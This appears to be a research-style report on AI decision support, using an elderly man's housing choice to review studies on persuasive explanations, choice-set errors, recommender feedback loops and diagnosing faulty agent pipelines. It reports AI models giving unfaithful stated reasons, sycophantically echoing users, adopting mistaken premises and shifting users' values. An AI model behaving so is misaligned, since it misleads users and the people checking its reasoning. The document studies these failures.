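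People are also bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI system's moral judgment of a scenario and its reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% where it contained an invented detail, but only 39% where it skipped an important premise or step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, so some of the 39% were probably guesses. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors, and their trust in the system was closely correlated with whether they agreed with its verdict. These omissions were gaps in an argument rather than missing drawbacks, but Tomas may have just as much trouble noticing that an explanation never mentions independence.

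Asking users whether they like the explanations won't reveal how much the wording influences them. Halimeh and colleagues had 529 people choose an instant coffee or a hotel from four options that matched their stated preferences. Two of the four had a sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging. People liked the explanations more when they stated this feature plainly, but their choices hardly changed. When the explanation framed the feature more favourably, 69% chose a sustainable option, and when it appealed to what most people do, 67% did. Both shares were significantly higher than with explanations that left sustainability out. All the options were good matches, so changing the wording may have done these people little harm.

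Explanations don't always encourage blind acceptance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when an AI system was wrong. In another experiment, by Landes and others, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. This wariness offers some protection against clumsy reasoning, but less against a fluent argument that omits the main drawback.

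### Personalised persuasion and sycophancy

Reasons tailored to the individual might persuade more than generic ones, but the evidence is mixed. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly personalised its messages.

Two papers differ in how they describe a debate experiment that Salvi and others published in 2025. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a persuader that had no personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) says that GPT-4 with demographic information outperformed human debaters. If the comparison was with humans, the 81.2% also includes any general advantage GPT-4 had over them, and is weaker evidence for the effect of personalisation. The same paper notes that other large studies found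 little benefit from tailoring a message that was already strong.

In two studies of donation appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that messages tailored to a different kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies. If explanations work like charity appeals, the safety version could put Tomas off, which would protect him from the system's mistake. The independence version would not protect him this way, because it appeals to a value he really holds.

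In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested personalised advice over a longer period. They had 992 people talk to an AI assistant about their relationships every day for five days. One version of the assistant used a survey about the user, another used summaries of earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information. In a separate task at the end, people who had used a personalised version accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others.

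After the first conversation, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, though the gap narrowed considerably over the five days. The version that relied on earlier conversations had none to use at that point, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off more than anything the assistant knew. The study didn't test whether reasons written to suit someone's values make a bad recommendation more acceptable.

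A related problem is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Akbulut and colleagues summarise research by Cheng and others, who found that LLM advice was more sycophantic than human advice across several models, and that it weakened people's intentions to act considerately in conflicts. *Opening the Black Box* says that models also often go along with a user's mistaken premise and then produce plausible reasons for it.

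Sycophancy could bias the advice in either direction, depending on who is typing. The assistant may give Tomas reasons to stay at home if he writes that he wants to, and give his daughter reasons to move him to a nursing home if she writes that he would be better off there. Both could believe that the assistant had weighed the options and agreed with them.

### Why explain in a person's own terms

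An explanation that ignored Tomas's concerns entirely would be of little use. He learns almost nothing from "Safety: 45", but if he reads "if you fell, help could take half an hour to arrive", he can picture the risk and decide how much it matters.

Reasons that people recognise as relevant are also easier to dispute. Ouerdane's *From Preference Elicitation to Explaining Decisions* (2022) illustrates this with an invented conversation in a watch shop. The seller recommends a watch because it is the best on price, colour and style. The customer asks how it beats a rival on price and learns that it costs 20 euros less. He doesn't want the guarantee included in that comparison, and without it the gap is 5 euros, which he considers too small to matter. He also realises that he prefers a classical style for everyday use. The seller then recommends the rival.

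The customer corrected both the comparison and the seller's understanding of his preferences because he could see what the recommendation depended on. If the seller had said only "This watch suits you best," the customer would have had nothing to correct. Ouerdane wants artificial advisers to work like the seller, revising their model of the user when the user objects to a reason.

A system can get these benefits without hiding anything if it adapts the words and examples to the person but keeps the balance of reasons the same. It can describe the nursing home's fixed mealtimes to Tomas as a loss of control over his day, and to a man who dislikes cooking as meals he doesn't have to cook. It should still tell both men that independence counted against the nursing home, and how much it assumed independence mattered to them.

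### Checking the reasons against the ranking

A developer can test a stated reason by changing the attribute it refers to and ranking the homes again. Making Tomas's own home safer reduces the nursing home's lead, as it should if safety supports the nursing home. His own home would rank first once its safety score passed 83.5. The explanation that cites independence fails this kind of test. If the system dropped independence from the sum, the nursing home's lead would grow from 19.25 points to 30.5, so independence can't have been a reason for recommending it.

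Without closeness to family, the nursing home still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 19.25 to 11.75, so closeness was also a real reason for the recommendation. With an all-in-one assistant, the developer can instead change a fact in the request, such as how quickly help would arrive after a fall, and count how often the recommendation changes over repeated runs.

Every explanation should also include the strongest reason against the recommendation. The system shouldn't choose that reason by its inferred weights alone, because they may be wrong. If it had given independence a weight of only 0.02, the 75-point difference would have counted for 1.5 points, less than the 2 points for cost, and the system would have told Tomas that the main drawback was cost. One good candidate is the attribute with the largest unweighted difference against the recommendation, which would still have been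 independence. Another is the attribute whose weight would have to change least to reverse the recommendation.

An opposite-profile test can reveal reasons that the system composed to suit the listener. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea on factual questions, asking models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Because either argument could look convincing alone, the error was visible only when the two answers were compared.

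For Tomas's decision, the developer would submit the same three homes twice, once for a man who puts independence first and once for a man who puts safety first:

| Recommendation | Reasons | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Change to match | The profile affects the ranking, as it should |
| Changes | Stay the same | The stated reasons probably don't explain the ranking |
| Stays the same | Stay the same | One home is better for both men, or the system ignores the profile |
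| Stays the same | Become opposite | The system may be choosing a home first and finding reasons to suit the listener |

The last result could be acceptable if one home were best for both independence and safety, since the system could then recommend it to each man for his own reason. None of Tomas's three options is best for both, so a system that recommends the nursing home to both men, praising its freedom to one and its staff to the other, has failed.

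The developer should again run each profile several times, and have people separately label the value behind each reason. When Park and colleagues checked their materials, readers could usually tell which value a single reply relied on. But when two replies recommended the same option for different reasons, readers rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average. An LLM judge gave every such pair in the final eight dilemmas a 4 or a 5. A developer who relied on an LLM judge alone could therefore overestimate how easily people notice when the reasons change.

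Tomas will normally see only one explanation, so he can't make this comparison unless the system also offers him the case for his own home, at the same length and in the same terms as the case for the nursing home. If he finds the case for his own home more convincing, the system should ask which reason persuaded him and check the weight it gave the attribute behind that reason.

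## Learning from the user's response

The system can treat Tomas's choice of home as new evidence about his values, but it also influenced that choice. In the earlier case, it searches only for places with staff on site, so it offers him the nursing home (option A) and the flat (option B) but not his own home (option C). He takes the flat, which is the better of the two for him.

If the system keeps no record of the list, it may later assume he chose from all three homes and conclude that he turned down his own. The next time he asks for help, it leaves out home care again, and his own decision now seems to justify the omission.

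A system that only counts the features of accepted options makes a similar mistake. Both of the homes Tomas could choose from had staff on site, but the system treats his choice as evidence that he values this.

### What one choice can show

A system that knows which options Tomas was actually shown can learn a good deal from his choice, even about his own home, which wasn't among them. Suppose again that the system is unsure only how to split a weight of 0.7 between independence and safety. Tomas would prefer the flat to the nursing home only if his weight on independence is above about 0.32, and his own home ranks first whenever that weight is above about 0.31. So if he chose the flat over the nursing home after careful thought, the system can infer that he would be better off in his own home.

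If the system assumes that he also turned down his own home, his weight on independence would have to be both below 0.30 and above 0.32. This contradiction could reveal that the menu is wrong. But a system that allows for careless choices, as it should, may attribute the contradiction to carelessness and leave the menu uncorrected.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this problem with a version of the logit model in which the menu is explicit:

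P(c | θ, M) = exp(β × V(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β × V(m, θ)), summed over every option m on the menu M

Here c is the person's choice, θ is a set of values the person might have, and V is what an option is worth to someone with those values. As before, β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. *Choice-set misspecification* means that the real menu the person chooses from differs from the menu the system assumes in its calculation. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

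Suppose the system considers only Tomas's true weights ("independence first") and the safety-first weights, and starts by giving "independence first" a probability of 20%. The table shows that probability, with β at 0.1 per point, after he takes the flat once, and after he makes the same choice from similar homes three times.

| Menu the system assumes | After one choice | After three choices |
|---|---|---|
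| Nursing home and flat (the true menu) | 46% | 90% |
| Nursing home, flat and own home | 21% | 23% |
| Flat and own home | 8% | 1% |

If the system uses the true menu, his choosing the flat once takes the probability just past the 45% at which the system would recommend his own home. If the system assumes that his own home was also available, the same choice barely changes the probability. A man who puts independence first would value his own home 12 points above the flat, and a man who puts safety first would value the nursing home 12.25 points above the flat. Both men would be about equally unlikely to take the flat, so the choice hardly distinguishes them.

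The mix-up behind the last row is less obvious. Suppose an assistant sends a care agency a shortlist of the flat and Tomas's own home. The agency has no carers free, so it shows him the flat and the nursing home instead, and doesn't tell the assistant. When he takes the flat, the assistant concludes that he prefers it to his own home, when the opposite is true. Each further choice of this kind makes the assistant more confident in its error.

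### Which mismatches do most harm

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the routes a person could choose from and the routes a robot assumed they could choose from. The simulated person showed the robot the best route across a grid from a limited set. The robot used that choice to infer how much the person minded crossing lava and taking longer, then planned its own route. The researchers measured how much worse the robot did than if it had known the person's actual options. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

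| Where the person's best option was | How the assumed menu differed from the real one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| On both menus | Too small | 0.04 |
| On both menus | Too large | −0.04 |
| On both menus | Each had options the other lacked | −0.001 |
| Only on the assumed menu | Too large | 0.23 |
| Only on the assumed menu | Each had options the other lacked | 2.06 |

Tomas's original case belongs in the fourth row, because the system adds his best option, his own home, to a menu that didn't include it. The mix-up with the care agency belongs in the last row, where a few large losses, the worst of them 24.7 points, raised the average. The median loss was zero in all five groups, because the robot often planned an equally good route despite its mistake.

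The losses in the first two rows cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either menu, swapping the real menu with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. A particular person can still lose from such a mismatch.

The last kind does so much harm because the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot assumes were available. The robot then infers that the person wants whatever makes that option bad. In one case, both available routes were poor, and the person took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the alternatives were all shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person liked long routes and lava.

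These results come from 24 simulated runs of each kind, mostly with randomly selected menus. Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot interpreted the person's choice as if they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and this mistake led to a loss of 0.67 points. Tomas could similarly fail to consider staying put if he took "Where should I live?" to mean "Where should I move to?"

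Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot that has to guess the menu should err toward a large one, which makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. That is sensible for an observer who can't see what the person was offered. But a system that wrote the menu itself doesn't need to guess, and it was wrong about Tomas because it assumed a larger menu than the one it gave him.

### Feedback loops in recommender systems

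Few people move house often enough for such errors to build up around one person, but the errors can build up across users. If 78-year-olds mostly see places with staff, they will mostly choose them, and a system that learns from their choices will predict that the next 78-year-old wants the same.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this kind of loop with communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item, influenced by their own taste and the item's position in the recommendations. Some systems trained on these choices once, while others retrained after every round on choices that their own earlier lists had influenced. The researchers compared these systems with an ideal one given every user's true tastes.

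When the system was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the effect soon faded. With repeated training, the excess similarity grew without a matching gain in how much users benefited. This happened with every method except random recommendations. Users whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's also tended to benefit least. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because the system's simplified profiles describe them badly.

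The finding about similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the algorithm rated most similar. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reproduced the simulation in *Simulation as Experiment*, they at first paired users by their true tastes, an equally reasonable choice that changed only one line out of hundreds in their code. By that measure, two of the algorithms made users' choices less alike than the ideal system did.

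Winecoff and colleagues also compare four simulation studies that seem to disagree about filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two attribute the narrowing to algorithms and two to users' own preferences and behaviour. One of the latter found that recommendations prevented a narrowing that would have happened without them. But the studies measured different things, and one person's choices can stay varied while different people's choices become more alike. For Tomas, what matters is whether the loop leads him to a worse home, which neither kind of similarity measures directly.

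Real platforms are harder to study because their records already reflect past recommendations. Chaney and colleagues mention research that looks for natural experiments in these records, but say it is unclear how well the results generalise. They also warn that tests on such records favour systems similar to the one that collected them. A new care adviser could therefore score well by predicting that people will accept whatever the old one offered.

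### When the conversation changes the person

So far Tomas's values have stayed fixed while the system misread them. The problem is harder if talking to the system also changes what he wants.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this with 200 adults in the US. Each participant read three real dilemmas that set personal interests against social ones, such as whether to take a better-paid job outside the city a partner prefers. After each dilemma, they wrote advice for the person involved and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

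Three groups of 50 participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before advising on it. The models' instructions were to help participants think without recommending anything, and didn't name any values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

After the conversations, participants gave personal values more priority relative to social values. Compared with the group that read the summary, they had shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the shift came from values such as achievement and power. The three models had similar effects, and participants' opinions of the models didn't predict how much their values shifted.

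By the third dilemma, the differences from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The whole session typically took less than half an hour, so the effect was short-lived. It could still matter if someone makes a decision, or a system records a preference, while it lasts. If an assistant infers and stores Tomas's weights at the end of a conversation, the stored profile may keep the temporary shift after his priorities have returned to normal.

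The experiment doesn't show that chatting would make Tomas value independence more, since the shift was mainly towards achievement and power. The participants were also advising strangers, so they had no personal stake in the decision. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the summary, and some of the effect may have come from the extra time spent thinking. Rahman and colleagues measured what people said about their values and didn't test whether the shift changed any decisions.

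The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which a chatbot was instructed to change people's moral judgments. After a five-minute chat, the changes lasted for two weeks. Neutral chats had no such effect.

### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this influence in everyday use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical help, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several measures. One measure was the potential for value judgment distortion, which arises when a user hands over moral judgments to the assistant. A "moderate" rating meant that the user regularly asked the assistant to decide what was right or wrong,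 and "severe" meant that they did so systematically.

Anthropic puts the severe rate at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and its chart shows moderate cases at about 1 in 210. In the moderate and severe cases, the assistant most often judged someone's character or told the user what to do. It might call a partner "toxic" and advise the user to leave. Nearly all of these users had asked for such judgments, and they rarely disagreed with the answers.

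These rates measure opportunities for harm rather than harm itself, because the researchers couldn't observe what users valued before or after a conversation. They looked for evidence that someone had made a value judgment that wasn't their own, and found none in the main sample. But their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so it would miss anyone who didn't notice their values had shifted.

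The ratings are approximate too. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level difference means the model could rate a case "severe" when a human rated it "moderate". Two of the paper's four authors, including the one who carried out the analysis, list Anthropic as their affiliation, and the results cover only Anthropic's assistant.

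A second sample, of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, is more directly relevant to systems that learn from users' responses. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. Many of those users had expressed regret, which probably explains the lower ratings.

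Approval given straight after advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice suited the person. If Tomas gives the nursing home recommendation a thumbs up because the explanation was reassuring, the system shouldn't count that as support for its weights.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which responses people will like. They used it to select answers to 360 invented prompts designed to invite this kind of dependence. This did not much change the rate of problematic answers, so training on what people like may do little to correct the problem.

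### Whether a shaped preference is still the person's own

Suppose Tomas talks to an assistant for several months, and it keeps bringing up falls. His weight on independence drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and his weight on safety rises by the same amount. The nursing home is now his best option under his new weights, but moving there would leave him 23.5 points worse off under his old ones. Whether advice to move is good therefore depends on which weights should be used to judge it.

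Sharma and colleagues focus on whether a judgment is authentic, meaning true to the person's own deeper and more lasting values. They argue that people have to discover these values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering them even if the aim is to help. On this view, Tomas's new weight is suspect if it came from the assistant's emphasis on falls. But they don't treat every influence as harmful, because someone can change their behaviour, or choose to defer to another person, and still act on their own values.

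One objection is that other people influence everyone's values. Tomas may have learned caution from other joiners and independence from his parents, and nobody would say those values aren't his. If outside influence disqualified a preference, he would have none left. He may also have had good reason to change his mind. If the assistant told him truthfully that help could take half an hour to reach him, and he had never thought about that, his new weight may reflect his interests better than the old one.

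The objection shows that influence alone can't disqualify a preference, but the kind of influence still matters. Learning a fact he would want to know is different from hearing about falls every week and never about what he would give up in a nursing home. A more useful test is whether he would keep the preference after learning how the assistant had influenced him and seeing what it had left out.

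That test can fail too, because the influence may also affect how he judges it. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them kept believing them. Tomas might likewise approve of his new priorities because months of conversation had made them seem obvious.

Accepting the new weights automatically also creates a practical problem. If developers measure regret by what a person wants after using the system, the system can reduce regret by changing what the person wants instead of improving its advice. Tomas's regret for the nursing home would fall from 23.5 points to zero even if the recommendation stayed the same. Developers should therefore record his weights before the advice begins and measure regret against both the old and new weights. If the results differ, they should show Tomas the difference and let him decide which priorities he stands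 by.

### Working out how much a choice reveals

The first safeguard is a log of what the person saw. For each choice, the system should record the options on the screen, their order, any label or preselected option, the explanation shown, and the conversation that led up to the choice. If another company displays the list, the log has to come from that company's screen. The system should also record which options the person opened, since they may never have reached one at the bottom of a long list. In Tomas's case, the system could get the missing information by asking, "Did you consider staying in your own home?" Freedman and colleagues propose a similar check, in which a robot that observes an unlikely choice asks the person what the options were.

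A system can then give less weight to choices that it steered. Suppose it shows Tomas all three homes with the nursing home already ticked, and 40% of people keep whatever is ticked. The system starts with a 50% probability that he puts safety first, and it keeps β at 0.1. If he accepts the nursing home, that probability rises to 91% when the system ignores the tick, but only to 65% when it allows for the tick.

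If he unticks the nursing home and picks his own home, the system should give that choice full weight as evidence. Only people who don't automatically keep the pre-ticked option can make that choice, and the model assumes they are equally common among both kinds of men. The probability that he puts independence first therefore rises to 88% with or without the correction.

When learning from many users, developers can give extra weight to choices of options that the system rarely showed. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting choices could increase the benefit to users and reduce the excess similarity between users, but they left a full study for later. Weighting can't help with an option that nobody saw, because there are no choices of it to weight.

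The system therefore also needs some choices that it hasn't steered. It could show a small share of users a broad list in random order, without a recommendation. If 60% of them chose to stay at home, compared with 10% of users who saw the usual list, choices from the usual list would be a poor guide to what people want. But the users who saw the broad list would get less help, which is hard to justify for someone who has to leave hospital on Friday. The system could instead ask people to choose between descriptions of homes before it gives any advice. This interferes less with the help they get, although they may choose differently when they actually have to move.

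Finally, the system should ask again later. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before a conversation or reassessing them afterward, to separate lasting priorities from those the conversation brought to mind. For Tomas, the system could repeat its main question about independence and safety a few days later, before any new discussion of care homes. If his answer has returned to what it was before the conversation, the system should discard the weights it inferred at the end of the conversation. If he needs to decide sooner, it can show him both answers.

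An answer that stays the same is better evidence, but the system may still have influenced it. In the experiment by Teng and others, the effects of deliberate persuasion lasted two weeks. Once Tomas has moved into the flat, his answers will also reflect his life there. He may be content there even if he would have been happier at home, so the system shouldn't count his contentment as evidence that he would have turned down his own home.

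## Tracing a bad recommendation to its stage

Tomas's contentment in a home is weak evidence that the advice was good, and if the advice was bad, his contentment can't show which stage needs repair. The final answer isn't much more help, because any of several mistakes could lead the system to recommend the nursing home, with the same regret of 23.5 points. The system may have mistaken his daughter's values for his, guessed his priorities from his age, misread a reply, or treated safety as overriding when it ranked the homes.

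Another problem with satisfaction and acceptance rates is that a fault can raise them. In the earlier experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied but also accepted more faulty responses. A ticked box can also raise acceptance. Suppose half of a system's users have Tomas's weights, half have the safety-first weights, and all of them see the nursing home ticked. If 40% keep whatever is ticked and everyone else picks the home that suits them best, 70% accept the recommendation. Removing the tick lowers average regret from 4.7 points to zero, but acceptance also falls to 50%, so a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would put the tick back.

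### Replacing one stage's output

To find the fault, a developer can correct one stage and rerun the pipeline:

1. Save the input and output of every stage, then rerun the case unchanged to see how much the result varies by itself.
2. Replace one stage's output with a correct version.
3. Rerun every later stage as it is, faults included.
4. Compare the regret before and after.
5. Repeat this for the other stages and for combinations of stages.

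Suppose that, as in the earlier example of a narrowed list, the system wrongly uses the safety-first weights for Tomas and a rule about age has kept his own home off the list. Correcting only the weights lowers the regret from 23.5 points to 12, correcting only the list leaves it at 23.5, and correcting both brings it to zero.

Tomas can't get the right advice unless the list includes his own home. But adding his home alone doesn't change the recommendation, because the wrong weights rank it last. A developer who tried one repair at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the list was fine.

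Step 3 matters because later stages may depend on the corrected one. If the system had left out his own home because of its weights rather than a rule about age, a new search with the true weights might have found it. Correcting the weights would then have removed all the regret, and the missing option would have been a carried error. A developer who corrected the weights but reused the old list would still have seen 12 points of regret and might have blamed the search.

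*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Editing what an agent sees at a late step measures only the edit's direct effect. If the original mistake has already changed the agent's surroundings, measuring the mistake's total effect requires going back to a point before it happened.

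They also give a reason to start with an unchanged rerun. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restarted five copies from each. In one test, the copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, or in 20 when the simulated tools failed more often. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. In Tomas's case, the assistant's memory or the care directory may have changed since he asked, and an unchanged rerun would help reveal that.

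### Sharing the loss between two faults

The credit for each repair depends on which one the developer makes first:

| Order of repair | Regret saved by correcting the weights | Regret saved by correcting the options |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, then options | 11.5 | 12 |
| Options, then weights | 23.5 | 0 |
| Average | 17.5 | 6 |

The averages in the last row are the *Shapley values* of the two repairs. In game theory, a Shapley value is one contributor's share of a joint result, calculated by averaging what that contributor adds over every possible order of adding the contributors. The shares always add up to the total, which is 23.5 here.

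The effects of the two faults, measured separately, don't add up to the total loss. Fixing only the weights in the faulty system recovers 11.5 points, about half of the loss, and adding only the missing option recovers nothing. If each fault is instead introduced alone into a correct system, the wrong weights lower the score by 23.5 points and the missing option by 12, for a total of 35.5, which is more than the loss.

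*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same difficulty in agents that fail only when two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible. In a simulation where two steps were equally responsible, the estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, and the total of 0.909 was close to the true 0.91. Shah tested the method only on simulations where the answer was known in advance.

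With eight stages, a developer would have to test 256 combinations of repairs to average over all 40,320 orders. Shah's method samples orders at random, which reduces the work but makes the result somewhat less precise.

The 6 points for the options measure their share of the blame, but repairing them will save either 0 or 12 points, so a developer deciding what to fix should look at the regret under each combination. The developer also shouldn't set priorities from one person's case. If the system already had the right weights for another man with Tomas's values, adding that man's own home to the list would save 12 points immediately.

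Correcting only one of two errors can make the advice worse. Suppose the inferred weights are wrong and a data error has given Tomas's own home a safety score of 85 instead of 45. With these weights, his home narrowly beats the nursing home, so the system gives the right advice by luck. If the developer corrects only the safety score, the nursing home returns to first place and the regret rises from zero to 23.5. The developer should correct the score and the weights together.

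### Human fixes in an image-captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used replacement to diagnose a system that captioned photographs. One component listed words for what it detected in the photograph, a language model wrote possible captions from those words alone, and a third component ranked the captions. For 1,000 photographs, the researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system and had people judge the new captions.

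| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The original satisfaction figure showed that the system often failed, but not which component to improve. The system's designers had wrongly expected that improving the word detector would help more than improving the ranking.

However, better ranking can't help when none of the options are suitable. For 19.2% of the photographs, most of the people correcting the ranking found no suitable caption among the ten they saw. Tomas has the same problem when his own home is missing from the options.

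The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 from correcting everything, so the faults interacted little on average, though they could interact in individual photographs. In one, the detector wrongly listed a computer beside a teddy bear wearing glasses. After people corrected the words, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person, which was worse than the original caption.

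Having people correct the language model's output cost $900 and improved satisfaction by 1.5 points, while having them correct the ranking cost $250 and improved satisfaction by 15.8 points. Those amounts paid for the diagnosis, and building a better component could cost far more. The corrections also represent a nearly perfect component, which a developer may not be able to build.

### Asking a model to find the fault

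Correcting every stage by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving an LLM the record of a failed run and asking where it went wrong. Early results were poor. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. On another set of failures, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a more structured method found the faulty step in 28% to 31% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for a plain LLM judge.

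Some of the low scores may come from treating one answer as correct when several are reasonable. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts were asked to mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of what the agents should have done.

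High scores can be misleading too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always blamed the last step matched 67% to 96% of the labels they examined, without reading the runs. They also replayed 596 failures by customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had given up while success was still possible, so no action had ruined the run.

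Many faults in decision support are also omissions. If the system never asks Tomas about independence, the record contains no bad question for a judge to find. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later stages can look more suspicious than the one at fault because they inherit its mistake. Someone reading Tomas's record might blame the ranking, even though it correctly applied the weights it received.

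*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) judges a diagnosis by whether acting on it works. In the test, 13 models each read 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop's back office, picked one step in each run and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the run to that point, made the change and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they repeated the agent's original action from the same point and subtracted its success rate from the rate with the change.

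The control matters because some runs succeed on a second try. When the researchers repeated the agent's own action at random steps, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the control, a worthless diagnosis could have seemed to fix more than a quarter of the failures. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but there were five failures that no model could repair. The 51.3-point gain isn't comparable with the 14.2% for finding the decisive step, because any change that made the run succeed counted, even if it didn't correct the original mistake.

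How often a model agreed with the others about which step was at fault poorly predicted how well it repaired the fault. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models most often but ranked eighth for repairs. That rank is uncertain because none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A single repair may not be enough for Tomas. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone turns failure into success. Correcting the weights does this if the developer defines success as a regret below 15 points, but neither repair does if success means recommending his own home.

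The simulated shop also has an exact test of success, such as whether a refund is correct to the cent. A developer can build such a test for simulated users with known weights, but not for Tomas. His corrected weights have to come from what he confirms, so the diagnosis is only as reliable as his confirmation.

### When one model does every job

An all-in-one assistant may not produce separate outputs for a developer to replace. Reading its reasoning is an unreliable substitute. The earlier study of stated reasons found that the attribute a model names as decisive often isn't the one that best explains its choices.

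LLM judges also rely heavily on written reasoning. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave three LLMs 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, each with one planted error. The models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs, but their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points without the agent's reasoning. Much of the evidence of the planted errors was in that reasoning, so a large drop isn't surprising. But if an assistant chose the nursing home because of Tomas's age and wrote only about his daughter, a judge relying on its stated reasons could easily blame the wrong assumption.

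Developers can instead test an assumption by changing what the model sees. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that holds everything before a decision fixed, edits only the information available at that point, and compares the answers over repeated runs. Suppose the assistant recommends the nursing home in 34 of 40 runs with the note "worries about falling" and in 18 of 40 without it. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 59, so the note affects the advice. To find out whether the note removes options or reorders them, the developer can give the assistant the same three homes with and without it.

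Even if deleting the note doesn't change the recommendation, the note may still be contributing to it. The assistant could draw the same conclusion from the original message about grab rails, so the developer should also try deleting both the note and the message.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a related method that replaces one of a model's earlier replies and then replays the user's later messages. A developer could use it to test whether the leading question about night nursing affected the advice. But Tomas was responding to that wording when he said one night a week would probably do, so if the developer substitutes a neutral question, Tomas would have to answer again.

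An assistant is easier to diagnose if it writes the profile, the list of options and the scores in separate steps, because a developer can edit each one. The developer should still check that later steps use the edited version.

An assistant's behaviour can also reveal its hidden assumptions. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this as a privacy attack in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, where an outsider uses an agent's visible choices to infer what it has retained about a user. One choice can have several explanations, so their method compares behaviour across tasks and leaves out claims that the evidence can't tell apart. On a scale where 1 means complete, error-free recovery, it scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best existing method. On three commercial services, it scored 0.500 against 0.180, though with only 20 retained facts per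 service.

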